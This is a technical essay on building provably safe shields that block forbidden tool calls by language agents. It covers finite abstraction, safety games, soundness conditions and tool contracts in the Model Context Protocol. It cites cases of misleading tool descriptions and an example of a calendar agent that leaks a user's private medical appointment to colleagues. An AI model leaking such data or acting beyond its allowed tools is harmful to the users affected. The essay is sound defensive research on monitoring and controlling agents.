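# Finite abstraction of language-agent action spaces for shield synthesis

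## Shields, finite alphabets and tool-using agents

A shield is a software component that sits between an agent and its environment and permits, blocks or replaces each action before it takes effect. Unlike an ordinary filter, a shield is computed in advance from a formal rule, with a proof that no permitted sequence of actions breaks the rule. The technique was developed in hardware design and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. In the classic examples, the agent picks from a short, fixed list of actions, such as opening or closing a valve, or turning a light red or green.

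A language agent, meaning a large language model that operates other software, has no such list. It writes its actions as text, which can include file paths, addresses, amounts of money and whole messages. To shield such an agent, one must first sort its possible outputs into finitely many kinds, a step called finite abstraction, and then compute the shield over those kinds. The difficulty is to keep harmless and dangerous actions in separate kinds.

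### Tool calls and the agent loop

A tool is a function that a program offers to a language model. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for connecting models to other software, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the protocol's current format for tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which lists the tool's arguments and their types. A weather tool might be named get_weather and take one argument, location, of type string. To call it, the model emits the name and a value for the argument, such as "New York", and the server returns a few lines of text with the temperature and conditions. If the call fails, the result is an error message, which the model can read before it tries again.

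Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the usual tool-use loop. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools. The model replies with one or more calls, and the application runs them, adds the results to the conversation and sends everything back. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. A shield belongs between the model's request and the application's execution of it. However, Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the application usually sees those calls only after they have run, which is too late for a shield inside the application to block them.

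An office assistant will serve as the example from here on. It has three tools, read_file(path), send_email(to, body) and transfer(to, amount), and its employer has laid down three rules:

- Rule A: once the assistant has read a file under /private, it sends no email to an address outside the company.
- Rule B: the total it transfers to any one recipient never exceeds 100.
- Rule C: no email to an outsider contains personal data.

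What the assistant actually emits, for instance transfer("bob", 40), is a concrete action.

### From a rule to a game

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, introduced shields for hardware. Their example is a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may be too complex to verify as a whole, yet a few things must hold: the two roads never have green together, both go red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes from one road to the other without a phase of red for both. A small circuit behind the controller can enforce this whatever the controller does, and their tool produced one in a fraction of a second. Earlier enforcement mechanisms halted a program at its first violation, or held its actions back until they proved harmless. Traffic lights allow neither, because they must show something at every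 instant. (A language agent is more forgiving in this respect. A tool call can wait, and a refusal costs one more turn of the loop.)

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied the idea to learning agents, and their construction fits the office assistant with little change. It starts from a safety property, which is a rule whose violations always show up after finitely many steps and can't be repaired by any later step. All three office rules are safety properties, since nobody can unsend an email. "The assistant eventually answers every question" is not a safety property, because after any finite number of steps the assistant may still answer later.

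A safety automaton represents such a rule with a finite set of states, a start state, a finite alphabet of letters, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and letter, and a set of safe states. A sequence of letters obeys the rule exactly when the automaton stays in safe states while reading it.

For rule A four letters are enough. Every call to read_file becomes read-private or read-other, depending on whether the path lies under /private, and every call to send_email becomes send-inside or send-outside. Each letter stands for a whole set of concrete actions. Transfers have no bearing on rule A, so the shield for it can let them pass. The automaton has a start state "clean", a state "exposed" for the time after a private read, and an unsafe state "violated":

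| State | read-private | read-other | send-inside | send-outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | exposed | clean | clean | clean |
| exposed | exposed | exposed | exposed | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

Rule A is about the past, but the table refers only to the present state because that state stores the relevant history. One bit is enough for rule A, however long the conversation runs. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) uses the same general technique for limits on speed and acceleration, which depend on several successive positions of a vehicle. Once the state stores those positions, the limit becomes a condition on the state alone.

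The next step is to treat the automaton as a two-player game between the agent and its environment. The agent picks letters, and the environment picks everything the agent does not control, such as the content of a file or the arrival of a message. The agent wins if the play stays in safe states forever. Treating the environment as an opponent, though it need not be hostile, makes the result hold for everything the designer's model allows the environment to do. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, this model may be very coarse, but behavior outside it counts as a win for the agent, so the guarantee no longer holds once the real environment departs from the model.

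The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. Geeraerts, Goossens and Stainer (2014), in *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games*, give the standard way to find it, which works backwards from the bad states:

1. Put all bad states into a losing set.
2. Add every state in which the environment is to move and has at least one move into the losing set.
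3. Add every state in which the agent is to move and all of its moves lead into the losing set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing new comes in. The winning region is whatever remains outside.

On a finite board, this procedure always stops, in time linear in the number of states and edges. In each state g, the shield then permits exactly the letters a for which the next state δ(g, a) lies in the winning region W.

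### The shield for rule A

The losing set begins as {violated}. None of the four letters leads there from clean. Send-outside leads there from exposed, but the other three letters do not, so exposed stays out of the losing set. The environment's moves, which are the text of a file or the reply to an email, do not affect the state. The computation therefore stops after one round with the winning region {clean, exposed}. The shield permits all four letters in clean. In exposed, it permits read-private, read-other and send-inside, and blocks send-outside.

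The assistant may read /reports/q3.txt, email a client about it, and then open /private/salaries.csv. After that, the shield blocks further emails to the client but still allows emails to a colleague. If the model puts the private read and the client email in a single reply, the outcome depends on which call the application handles first, so the application has to fix an order and the shield has to follow it.

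For rule A alone, the game adds nothing to what a programmer could write as one if-statement, but it helps when rules interact. Suppose the company adds a service rule that requires the assistant's next action after a question arrives from an outside customer to be an email to an outside address. The clean and exposed states now each come in two versions, with and without a question waiting. In exposed with a question waiting, an outside email breaks rule A and any other action breaks the service rule, so this state joins the losing set. In exposed with no question waiting, the assistant cannot prevent one from arriving after its next action, so that state joins too. Every read-private action therefore leads into the losing set, and the finished shield forbids the assistant to open any private file, a prohibition found in neither rule. A checker that compared each action with each rule separately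 would allow the private read and leave the assistant with no permitted action once a customer wrote in.

Alshiekh and colleagues show the same effect in a 100-liter water tank. Water can flow in at up to two liters a second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield, synthesized from a game with 602 states, blocks the valve from opening once the level is above 93 liters, because six more liters may flow in before the valve can close again.

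A shield of this kind is also as lenient as a safe shield can be. It blocks an action only if, after that action, the environment could force a violation. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this depends on the rule being absolute. They prove that when a rule tolerates harm up to some probability, no shield can in general guarantee that bound without interfering with some safe agent.

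### Before the choice or after it

A shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses or correct its choice afterward. Alshiekh and colleagues call these shields preemptive and post-posed, while *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) calls them pre-shields and post-shields. In theory the difference is slight. Heck and colleagues convert a post-shield into a pre-shield by listing every action that the post-shield would leave unchanged, and convert a pre-shield into a post-shield by replacing any choice not on the list with a safe one.

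The difference matters more for a language agent. A pre-shield cannot list every permitted email. It can at most withdraw a tool temporarily or tell the model which kinds of call are allowed. A post-shield has trouble replacing a forbidden action. In the water tank, the valve can execute "close" directly. In the office, the shield might replace send-outside with send-inside, but send-inside is only a letter of the finite alphabet, and somebody still has to decide which colleague gets the message and what it says. Refusing the call is easier. The application withholds it and returns an error in place of the tool's result, and the model can propose something else.

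### What an infinite action set breaks

The assistant emits `read_file` with a path, not the letter `read-private`, and there are infinitely many paths. The set of tool names is finite, because the agent works from a finite list of tools and, under the Model Context Protocol, a name should have at most 128 characters from a small character set. But for many arguments, the schema specifies only the type `string`. One of the protocol's examples is a database tool whose query argument can be any text in the query language SQL. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) counts free text addressed to a reader as part of the action space, in addition to tool calls.

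A limit on output length makes the action space finite, but still too large for an algorithm that has to visit every action. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which it writes), an argument of only twenty tokens has 10^100 possible values.

The problem first arises in step 3 of the computation, which checks whether all of the agent's moves lead into the losing set. This takes four table look-ups when the alphabet has four letters, but when the actions are strings it requires a proof about an infinite set. The shield also can no longer be a table with an entry for each state and action, since that table would be infinite.

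The number of states can also become infinite, as under rule B. If amounts are whole numbers, one recipient needs 101 safe states, one for each total from 0 to 100. Ten recipients need 101^10, more than 10^20, and the number of recipients is unbounded because a recipient is just another string. On an infinite board, the losing set may keep growing forever. Heim and Dimitrova (2026), in *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games (Full Version)*, note that solving such games is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer for all of them. In one of their examples, the standard method takes about 200 nearly identical rounds to settle, raising the bound on a counter by one each time, and in other games it never settles.

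A program can still check each call as it arrives. It can enforce rule B, for example, by keeping a running total for each recipient so far. But we lose the computation in advance, and with it the ability to refuse a step that is harmless in itself but leaves no safe way to continue.

The usual remedy is to restore a finite alphabet with an abstraction map, which assigns a letter to each concrete action, and to play the game over the letters. Work on shields has long abstracted states in this way. The tank's specification distinguishes only three water levels (below 1, from 1 to 99, above 99), and Pranger and Könighofer have the user write a short function that translates what the agent observes into a state of the model. Recent shields for language agents abstract actions too. In *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), the game ranges over tools alone, and a separate check handles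 the arguments. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) uses a finite catalog of call types, one of which hands control to a human.

The proof behind the shield then covers sequences of letters. It extends to files and emails only if the abstraction is sound, meaning that every run the shield permits is safe in the concrete system. For rule A this requires, among other things, that no path mapped to the letter read-other opens a private file. An abstraction that maps /reports/../private/salaries.csv to read-other because it begins with /reports is unsound on most systems, where that path opens the private salaries file.

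## What it means for an abstraction to be sound

An abstraction covers both actions and states. The abstraction map assigns each concrete action c a letter α(c), and γ(a) is the set of all concrete actions mapped to the letter a. For example, γ(send-inside) is the set of all calls to send_email with a recipient inside the company, whatever the message contains. A shield that works with letters cannot distinguish between the members of γ(a), so it permits either all of them or none.

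A concrete state consists of everything that can affect the future, such as the files on disk, the contents of the mailboxes and the calls made so far. An abstract state is the short record that the shield keeps of it. For example, the abstract state "clean" describes every concrete state in which the assistant has not yet read a private file.

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, a letter may be a bare tool name or a tool name refined by argument classes. An argument class is a set of argument values that give the same answers to a few chosen yes-or-no tests, such as "the path lies under /private". The abstract state must capture anything else that affects the outcome. For example, whether a transfer of 60 breaks rule B depends on earlier transfers. A letter such as pay-60 does not include those, so the abstract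 state needs some record of them.

### Three conditions and a proof

Count as one step an action together with everything the environment does before the next action. Suppose that the abstract game starts in its winning region, in a state that describes the real starting situation. The shield then protects the concrete system if three conditions hold:

1. Coverage: if the shield's record describes the concrete state and the agent takes any action behind a letter a, the next record describes the outcome, whatever the environment does, and is one of the successors that the abstract game allows after a.
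2. Safe records: a safe abstract state describes only concrete states in which no violation has occurred.
3. Fallback: in every state of the winning region, the shield permits at least one letter for which the application can always carry out some action.

The proof shows by induction that after every step the shield's record lies in the winning region W and describes the concrete state. This is true at the start. Suppose it is true after n steps, and the agent then takes an action c. The shield permits c only if every successor the abstract game allows after α(c) lies in W. By coverage, the next record is one of those successors and describes the outcome, so the claim is true after n + 1 steps. Since W contains only safe states, the condition on records rules out a violation at any step, and the fallback condition ensures that the agent always has a permitted action. The proof requires no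 assumption about the language model, so it holds even if the model makes mistakes or an attacker controls it.

The map violates coverage if it assigns a read of /reports/../private/salaries.csv to read-other. After that read, the assistant holds private data, but the record is still marked "clean". No rule is broken until the assistant emails a client. The shield labels that email correctly but allows it because the record is wrong. A mistake in the map can therefore cause a violation many steps later, at an action that the map handles correctly.

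Coverage also applies to the environment model, which Alshiekh and colleagues require to accept every sequence of events that the real environment can produce. The model may also accept sequences that never occur, but this makes the shield stricter. When nobody knows the environment well enough to guarantee coverage, a weaker guarantee is possible. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) uses data to estimate a set of safe states that lies inside the true safe set with a stated probability.

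The fallback condition is easy to overlook because a valve can usually stay closed. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* makes the condition explicit for language agents: every abstract state permits HALT, which hands control to a human. In the experiments with language models, the shield blocked forbidden calls and asked the model again, then chose HALT at the fourth refusal in a row. A blocked call has no effect on the environment, so the record doesn't change. But refusing is a valid fallback only when the rules allow the agent to wait. If the company required an answer to every customer within an hour, a shield that kept refusing would eventually cause a violation. A shield that relied on sending a standard reply would fail when the mail server was down.

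In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) call a shield sound if every policy (a way of choosing actions) that complies with it is safe. A shield that permits nothing would be sound by this definition, since no policy could comply with it. They define the requirement that some policy can comply as a separate condition, called realizability.

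### Abstract interpretation and simulation relations

These conditions have a long history outside shielding. Abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis, computes with descriptions of data, such as "positive", instead of the data themselves. Dams and Namjoshi (2004) state the general requirement that a property that holds of the abstract program should also hold of the concrete one. For a safety property of a single program, it is enough for the abstraction to include every run of the concrete program, even if it also includes others, because if the larger set of runs contains no violation, neither does the smaller one.

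In a game, a sound abstraction has to restrict the agent's moves and enlarge the environment's choices. An abstraction that gave the agent extra moves could let it win with a move it does not have. But if a weakened agent can win against a strengthened environment, the real agent can win against the real one. *Abstract interpretation of game properties* (Henzinger, Majumdar and colleagues, 2000) extended the theory of abstraction to games in this way. *Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (2015) similarly gives one player an under-approximation of its moves and the others an over-approximation of theirs, and proves that a win in the abstract game carries over to the original. In a shield over letters, the agent is restricted because it can use a letter only if every action it represents is acceptable.

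Control engineers face a similar problem when they compute a controller for a machine with infinitely many states from a finite model of it. They connect the two systems by a simulation relation, which pairs concrete states with abstract ones and guarantees that the steps of the two systems match. Calbert, Girard and Jungers (2024), in *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control*, compare five such relations. Two of them matter most here, and they differ in what they demand when the abstract controller chooses an input:

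| | Which concrete action must work | Which abstract states must be allowed successors |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating simulation | at least one, which may depend on the exact concrete state | at least one that matches the outcome |
| Feedback refinement | the very action that the abstract controller chose | every one that matches the outcome |
| Shield over letters | every action behind the letter | the one that the shield records |

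*Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) introduced the stricter relation because alternating simulation is too weak for a controller that sees only abstract states. In one of the paper's examples, two concrete states share an abstract state. Input 1 leads out of the first and input 0 leads out of the second, while the other input leaves the machine where it is. Alternating simulation holds because each concrete state has a suitable input, but a controller that sees only the abstract state cannot determine which input to use.

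For a shield, even "at least one suitable action exists" would be the wrong promise, since the language model chooses the action. One can bring the shield into the engineers' framework by letting the agent choose only a letter and treating the choice of the action behind it as a move of the environment. If each concrete state also has exactly one abstract state H(s), coverage becomes the condition that *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) gives for feedback refinement:

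H(δ(s, a)) ⊆ δ′(H(s), a)

Here δ(s, a) contains every possible outcome, in the concrete state s, of every action that the letter a represents, and δ′ gives the successors in the abstract game. Feedback refinement also requires every letter available in the abstract state to be available in the concrete one, which is a stricter version of the fallback condition.

Reissig and colleagues prove that the relation is necessary as well as sufficient. If the abstract system correctly predicts the concrete one under every controller that fits it, the relation must hold. A designer with one rule in mind may not need full coverage, because the missing behavior may be irrelevant to that rule. But a finite model meant for reuse with rules not yet written does need it.

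Research on planning uses "sound" for a different property. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance, 2025) describes a framework in which a sound abstraction guarantees that every plan that works at the abstract level has at least one working version at the concrete level. Its examples include merging book_hotel and book_airbnb into book_accommodation, and dropping the argument for the view from a hotel room. Suppose a company allows hotels and forbids private rentals. The merged action is still useful to a planner, which can later carry it out as a hotel booking, but a shield that permits the merged action also permits the rental. An abstraction that works well for planning therefore needs a separate check before it is used in a shield.

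### Which way an error may go

Often nobody can determine exactly whether a predicate is true. The abstraction can still be sound if its errors are in the safe direction. Which direction is safe depends on the predicate's role in the rule.

Under rule A, the predicate "the assistant has read private data" can only lead to prohibitions. The shield must over-report it, by recording "exposed" whenever a private read may have happened, because a wrong "true" only blocks some harmless emails, while a wrong "false" can let a leak through. If the company adds a rule that any transfer above 50 needs a manager's approval, the predicate "a manager has approved" can only lead to permissions, so the shield must under-report it. For example, a message reading "should be fine, let me check" must not count as approval. If the manager later withdraws the approval and the shield keeps the old record, that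 record becomes an unsafe over-report.

Over-reporting a predicate is safe if switching it from false to true can turn a compliant run into a violation but never the reverse. If the switch can only turn violations into compliant runs, under-reporting is safe instead. Similarly, under rule B the shield may round amounts up but not down. If it rounded down to multiples of 20, two transfers of 59 to the same person would count as 80 in total, although the recipient received 118.

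In *Abstraction for Branching Time Properties*, Namjoshi applies the corresponding principle to a system's steps. The abstraction may add steps when a property must hold after every possible next step, and may remove steps when the property only needs to hold after one.

Some predicates pass neither half of the test. One example is "the recipient is outside the company", when it is used for both rule A and the earlier service rule about answering outside customers. If an address's status is unknown, no single yes-or-no answer is safe for both rules. Rule A requires counting the address as outside, because the email may be a leak, but the service rule requires counting it as inside, because the email may not reach a customer.

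The solution is to store two answers, "possibly outside" and "certainly outside", which adds a third letter, send-unsure. This letter counts as send-outside under Rule A and as send-inside under the service rule. The shield then permits an email to an unknown address only when the state is clean and no question is waiting. *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023) uses the same method for the abilities of groups of agents. Each agent has a set of "may" actions, which bounds its real options from above, and a smaller set of "must" actions, which bounds them from below.

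Errors in the safe direction still block harmless actions, and they block more when the rule depends on earlier actions. Suppose the labeler, the component that assigns letters, has a 1 percent chance of wrongly marking each harmless read as private, independently of the others. If a rule applied to each read separately, 1 percent of harmless reads would cause trouble. Under rule A, a single mistake puts the session in the exposed state permanently. The chance of completing a hundred harmless reads without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so almost two thirds of such sessions would lose the ability to email clients even though they never touched a private file.

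### When an exact abstraction exists

An exact abstraction is sound and never causes the shield to block a compliant action. The shield may still block an action that obeys the rule for now but leaves no safe way to continue, but it would do the same if it used concrete actions. For a rule about the agent's own actions, a clear criterion determines when a finite alphabet can be exact.

Call two concrete actions c and d equivalent if swapping one for the other, at any place in any run, never changes whether the run complies with the rule. Formally, if L is the set of compliant finite runs, then c and d are equivalent when for all sequences of actions u and v

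ucv ∈ L if and only if udv ∈ L.

An abstraction map that assigns a letter to each action separately is exact for a rule if a run's sequence of letters always determines whether the run complies. An exact map with a finite alphabet exists if and only if the actions fall into finitely many equivalence classes, where two actions are equivalent if replacing one with the other at any point in a run never changes whether the run complies.

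If there are finitely many classes, the classes can serve as the letters. Two runs with the same sequence of letters then differ only in that some actions in one have equivalent actions in the other. Swapping these one at a time never changes compliance, so both runs comply or neither does. Conversely, suppose a finite alphabet works, and let c and d be actions with the same letter. Then ucv and udv have the same sequence of letters for every u and v, so both comply or neither does, and c and d are equivalent. Actions from different classes therefore need different letters, so there can't be more classes than letters.

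In formal language theory, this relation, applied to whole words, is called the syntactic congruence. *Syntactic Complexity of Ideal and Closed Languages* (2010) explains that two words are equivalent when they transform the states of the smallest automaton for the language in the same way. The classes for rule A can therefore be found quickly from its table. A private read takes clean to exposed and leaves the other states alone, and an outside email takes exposed to violated. Everything else, including other reads, emails to colleagues and all transfers, changes no state. Rule A thus has three classes, so one of the four letters used earlier was unnecessary but harmless.

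The same argument shows that every rule with finitely many states has an exact finite alphabet, even if the set of concrete actions is infinite. Each action defines a function from states to states, and n states allow only n^n such functions. Rule A has three states, so 27 functions are possible, but its actions produce only three of them. If one rule has m classes and another has k, pairing their letters gives an exact alphabet for both rules together, with at most m·k letters.

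The converse fails, because a rule may need few letters and still have infinitely many states. For example, the rule that outside emails must never outnumber the approvals so far has three classes, for approvals, outside emails and everything else, but the shield has to track how many approvals remain unused, and that number has no upper limit. Counting states requires a different relation, Myhill-Nerode equivalence, under which two past runs are equivalent if every continuation is compliant after both or after neither. It too makes sense for infinite alphabets, as *Automata theory in nominal sets* (2014) notes.

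Rule B fails the test for letters. After transfer(r, 60), a second transfer(r, 60) breaks the cap of 100, but transfer(s, 60) to a different recipient s does not. The two actions are therefore not equivalent, and the same holds for any other pair of recipients. Since recipients are strings, there are infinitely many equivalence classes, so no finite alphabet can be exact.

Amounts also matter, because after transfer(r, 60), a further transfer of 40 to r is compliant and one of 41 is not. With whole-number amounts, each recipient contributes 100 classes, one for each amount from 1 to 100. Transfers of larger amounts are violations regardless of recipient, so they form one more class, and all actions that move no money form another. A company with a fixed list of ten payees would have 1,002 classes, so it would have an exact finite alphabet, though the number of states would still be enormous.

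The criterion concerns whether the map exists, not how to compute it. For example, Rule C has only two classes: emails to outsiders that contain personal data, and everything else. Two letters are therefore enough, but the hard part is deciding which letter to assign to a given email, and the criterion doesn't help with that.

The result also applies only to maps that take each action in isolation. A map that took all earlier transfers as input as well could represent rule B exactly with two letters, "within the cap" and "over the cap". But that map would be checking the rule itself, and its running totals would not be available for planning ahead in the finite game. A machine that stores recipients and totals as values can enforce rule B exactly, but its alphabet is no longer finite.

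The environment can make an abstraction inexact even when the letters fit the rule perfectly. Under rule A, reading a public file and emailing a colleague are equivalent, yet only the email can prompt a reply. If another rule makes such replies dangerous, the finite game must allow a reply after any action in the merged class, which makes the shield too strict. Alshiekh and colleagues call their shields minimally interfering, but this holds only relative to the abstraction. For every action the shield blocks, they construct an environment that fits the abstraction and gives the action a real chance of causing a violation, though the actual environment may be less dangerous.

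Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also need an additional assumption, that each abstract history corresponds to only one concrete history, to prove that their shield lets the agent keep almost all of its achievable reward. Soundness does not require this assumption. It fails for an office assistant, since "read a public file, then emailed a colleague" covers many different concrete histories. Because the assumption is only a sufficient condition, a shield for such an assistant might still be lenient, but their theorem does not guarantee it.

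### A coarse abstraction for rule B

Since no finite alphabet is exact for rule B, a finite shield has to block some compliant runs. The simplest sound version keeps a single counter for all recipients and rounds every amount up to a multiple of 20. Its letters are `pay-20`, `pay-40`, `pay-60`, `pay-80`, `pay-100`, `pay-over` for amounts above 100, and `other` for actions that move no money. Each payment adds its rounded amount to the counter. The values 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 are the safe states, and any value above 100 means "violated".

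To check soundness, let a counter value T describe every concrete state in which the assistant has paid no recipient more than T. The initial counter value describes the initial state, because all totals are 0. If a transfer of x rounds up to a, the recipient's new total is at most T + x, which is at most T + a, and nobody else's total changes, so coverage holds. The condition on records also holds, because a counter value of at most 100 implies that no recipient has received more than 100. The letter *other* is always available as a fallback, because the assistant can stop paying.

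The price appears in runs that obey rule B but that the shield cuts short:

| Run | True totals if the run completes | Counter | Effect of the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| transfer("bob", 60), transfer("carol", 60) | Bob 60, Carol 60 | 60, then 120 | blocks the transfer to Carol |
| transfer("bob", 41), twice | Bob 82 | 60, then 120 | blocks the second transfer |
| transfer("bob", 1), six times | Bob 6 | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100, then 120 | blocks the sixth transfer |

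The first run fails because Bob and Carol share a counter, and the other two fail because of rounding. Rounding is easier to fix. With a step of 1 instead of 20, the counter has 101 safe values and nothing is lost to rounding. To reduce the loss from sharing, the company could give each of its three most frequent payees a separate counter and keep a fourth for everyone else. With steps of 20, this makes 6^4 = 1,296 safe states, and the shield remains sound because one of the counters always bounds each recipient's total. But rule B has no time limit, so the shared counter never goes down. Once the assistant has paid a total of 100 to people without their own counter, it can't pay any of them again or pay anyone new.

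A designer can estimate such losses by solving a second game that errs in the other direction. *Localized Attractor Computations for Infinite-State Games* (2024) constructs pairs of finite games, one underestimating the concrete winning region and the other overestimating it. For rule B, the shared counter gives the cautious game. An optimistic game could treat every transfer as going to a new recipient, so that only single transfers above 100 break the rule. Any transfer that the optimistic game forbids is a true violation, and any that the cautious game permits is safe. The cautious game forbids both the transfer to Carol and a second transfer of 60 to Bob, while the optimistic game permits both. The transfer to Carol is harmless but the one to Bob is a violation, and to distinguish them the shield must check whether the two recipients are the same.

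## Where the meaning of a tool call comes from

The coverage condition requires the shield's next record to describe the outcome of every action mapped to a letter, so whoever writes the abstraction map has to know what each call does. The input schema gives little of this information. It specifies that send_email takes two strings, to and body, so an application can reject a call that lacks one of them. But a tool that only saves a draft could have the same schema, and so could a tool that sends the message and forwards a copy to an advertiser.

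Knowledge of a tool's effects has to come from sources other than its schema, even when the schema is well formed. Malformed schemas do not appear to be the problem. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally run servers at random from the official MCP registry. Of these, 195 started, and none of their 2,766 tools had a fatal schema error.

### Names, descriptions and annotations

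The server's author chooses a tool's name and writes its description, and nobody else has to confirm either. A name may not even determine which code runs, because under the protocol, names need to be unique only within one server. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that when two servers both offered send_email, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, always called the one listed first, regardless of which one the model had chosen. A shield therefore has to label the call that the application will actually make, by both server and tool.

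Descriptions contain more information, but they are often wrong. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare 17,030 descriptions with the code behind them and found 1,907 mismatches across 775 of 2,214 servers. When people rechecked 200 of the pairs the model had passed, they found five more mismatches, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

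How much a mismatch matters to a shield depends on whether the description makes the tool look more or less dangerous than it is. In the most common kind, 35 percent of mismatches, the description included a function that the code lacked. This makes the shield too strict if the missing function is an effect, but unsafe if it is a safeguard. For example, the description of one tool for placing orders on an exchange included a confirmation prompt that was not in the code. Another quarter of the mismatches were mainly undeclared side effects. One tool was described as converting a local PDF file to text, but it also uploaded the file to an outside service. A map for rule A based on that description would let a private file leave the company.

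The Model Context Protocol also has behavior annotations, which are optional yes-or-no hints. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the four that exist, with their defaults:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | the tool does not modify its environment | false |
| destructiveHint | its changes may destroy something, instead of only adding | true |
| idempotentHint | repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false |
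| openWorldHint | it deals with an open set of outside parties | true |

The current Model Context Protocol specification, revised in July 2026, requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. Each hint in an annotation defaults to the worst case, so a server's value can only repeat that default or relax it. A shield must not relax anything based on an untrusted server's hints, so only hints from trusted servers, such as one the company runs itself, can be useful to it.

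Many tools have no hints. Afsar found none on 58.8 percent of tools, and each server annotated either all of its tools or none. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) counted annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 open-source applications and development kits that run agents, and found that a destructive hint changed nothing in 39 of them. It also found destructive tools that their developers had marked as harmless. Even if all 41 asked the user before running any tool not marked as harmless, the destructive tool would still run without approval in 5.4 percent of the pairings of an application with a destructive tool.

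Even accurate hints would be coarse, because they describe a tool rather than an individual call. For example, read_file has the same hints whether it reads from /reports or /private. The hints' vocabulary is also ambiguous. Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive because nobody can undo it, but the protocol distinguishes destructive changes from additive ones, and an email is arguably additive.

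According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, richer annotations for trust and sensitivity were still a draft in April 2026. The protocol's maintainers also say that if a proposal is valuable only when the annotation is true, it requires a contract, and that contracts belong in the software that enforces them. A shield's proof requires true statements about tools' effects, so by this test it needs contracts.

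### Contracts written by engineers

A tool contract states when a call may run and what it changes. *Contract2Tool* (2026) traces the idea to STRIPS and PDDL, automated-planning formalisms that describe each action by its preconditions and effects. In *ToolGate* (2026), a contract has the form {P} t {Q}. The precondition P must hold in the recorded state before tool t runs, and the postcondition Q relates that state to the result the tool returns. If the result satisfies Q, an update function computes the new state.

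Testing a tool call's result can keep the record accurate, but it happens too late to stop an email and may miss effects that leave no trace in the result. A shield needs to know the possible effects before the call. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) proposes effect contracts for this purpose, which list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send, the recipients, and the changes it may make to outside systems. The check can miss a violation if the contract omits real effects, and it blocks permitted work if the contract lists effects that never occur.

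An engineer who has reviewed the tool usually vouches for its contract. *ToolFence* (2026) keeps the results of such reviews in a manifest that records each tool's identity, parameter schema and effect class. The model receives a separate catalog, which may include third-party descriptions. A misleading description can therefore affect what the model proposes, but not what the monitor checks.

The weak points are labor and age. Somebody has to write a contract for every tool and revise it whenever the tool changes. *Contract2Tool* points out that earlier work usually assumes the contracts already exist, and tries to learn them from evidence about the tools instead. (Estimates of transition behavior from logs come with a different kind of guarantee.)

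### Hazard analysis and required labels

An engineer also has to decide which effects to include in the contract. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose basing this decision on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other high-risk fields for finding hazards in the interactions between components. Their example is a calendar agent with the tools `list_events`, `update_event` and `send_email`. A user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues, even though there is no attacker and each tool works as intended.

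The analysis proceeds in five steps:

1. List the people affected, here the user and the other attendees.
2. Write down what each of them values and turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss. The attendees value timely news, so a delay is a loss.
3. Find behavior of the system that could cause each loss, such as an email with private information.
4. Decide which losses are serious enough to address, and state requirements. Emails may contain only essential event details unless the user authorizes more, and the agent must promptly report every change to the other attendees.
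5. Turn the requirements into specifications about tools and data. All event details are private to people who are not attending, anything derived from private data is at least as private, and send_email may not include data private to its recipient. Each update_event must be followed directly by one send_email to every attendee.

Doshi and colleagues then sort flows into four groups: those the system always blocks, those it requires, those it allows without asking, and those that need the user's confirmation. These groups can conflict. One cautious option they mention is to block send_email after any call to list_events. A shield that enforced both this block and the duty to notify attendees would have to forbid any change to a shared event after list_events, and the agent could no longer do its job. Rule A and the service rule likewise force a shield to forbid an earlier step. Doshi and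 colleagues also suggest a more flexible option, in which the agent masks unrelated events before it writes the email.

To enforce the specifications, a monitor needs facts that the protocol's optional hints do not supply. The proposal would require every server to provide at least three labels:

- Capability: what the tool can do, for example read only, read and write, or execute.
- Confidentiality: whether the data are sensitive.
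- Trust level: whether the tool's outputs are verified or untrusted.

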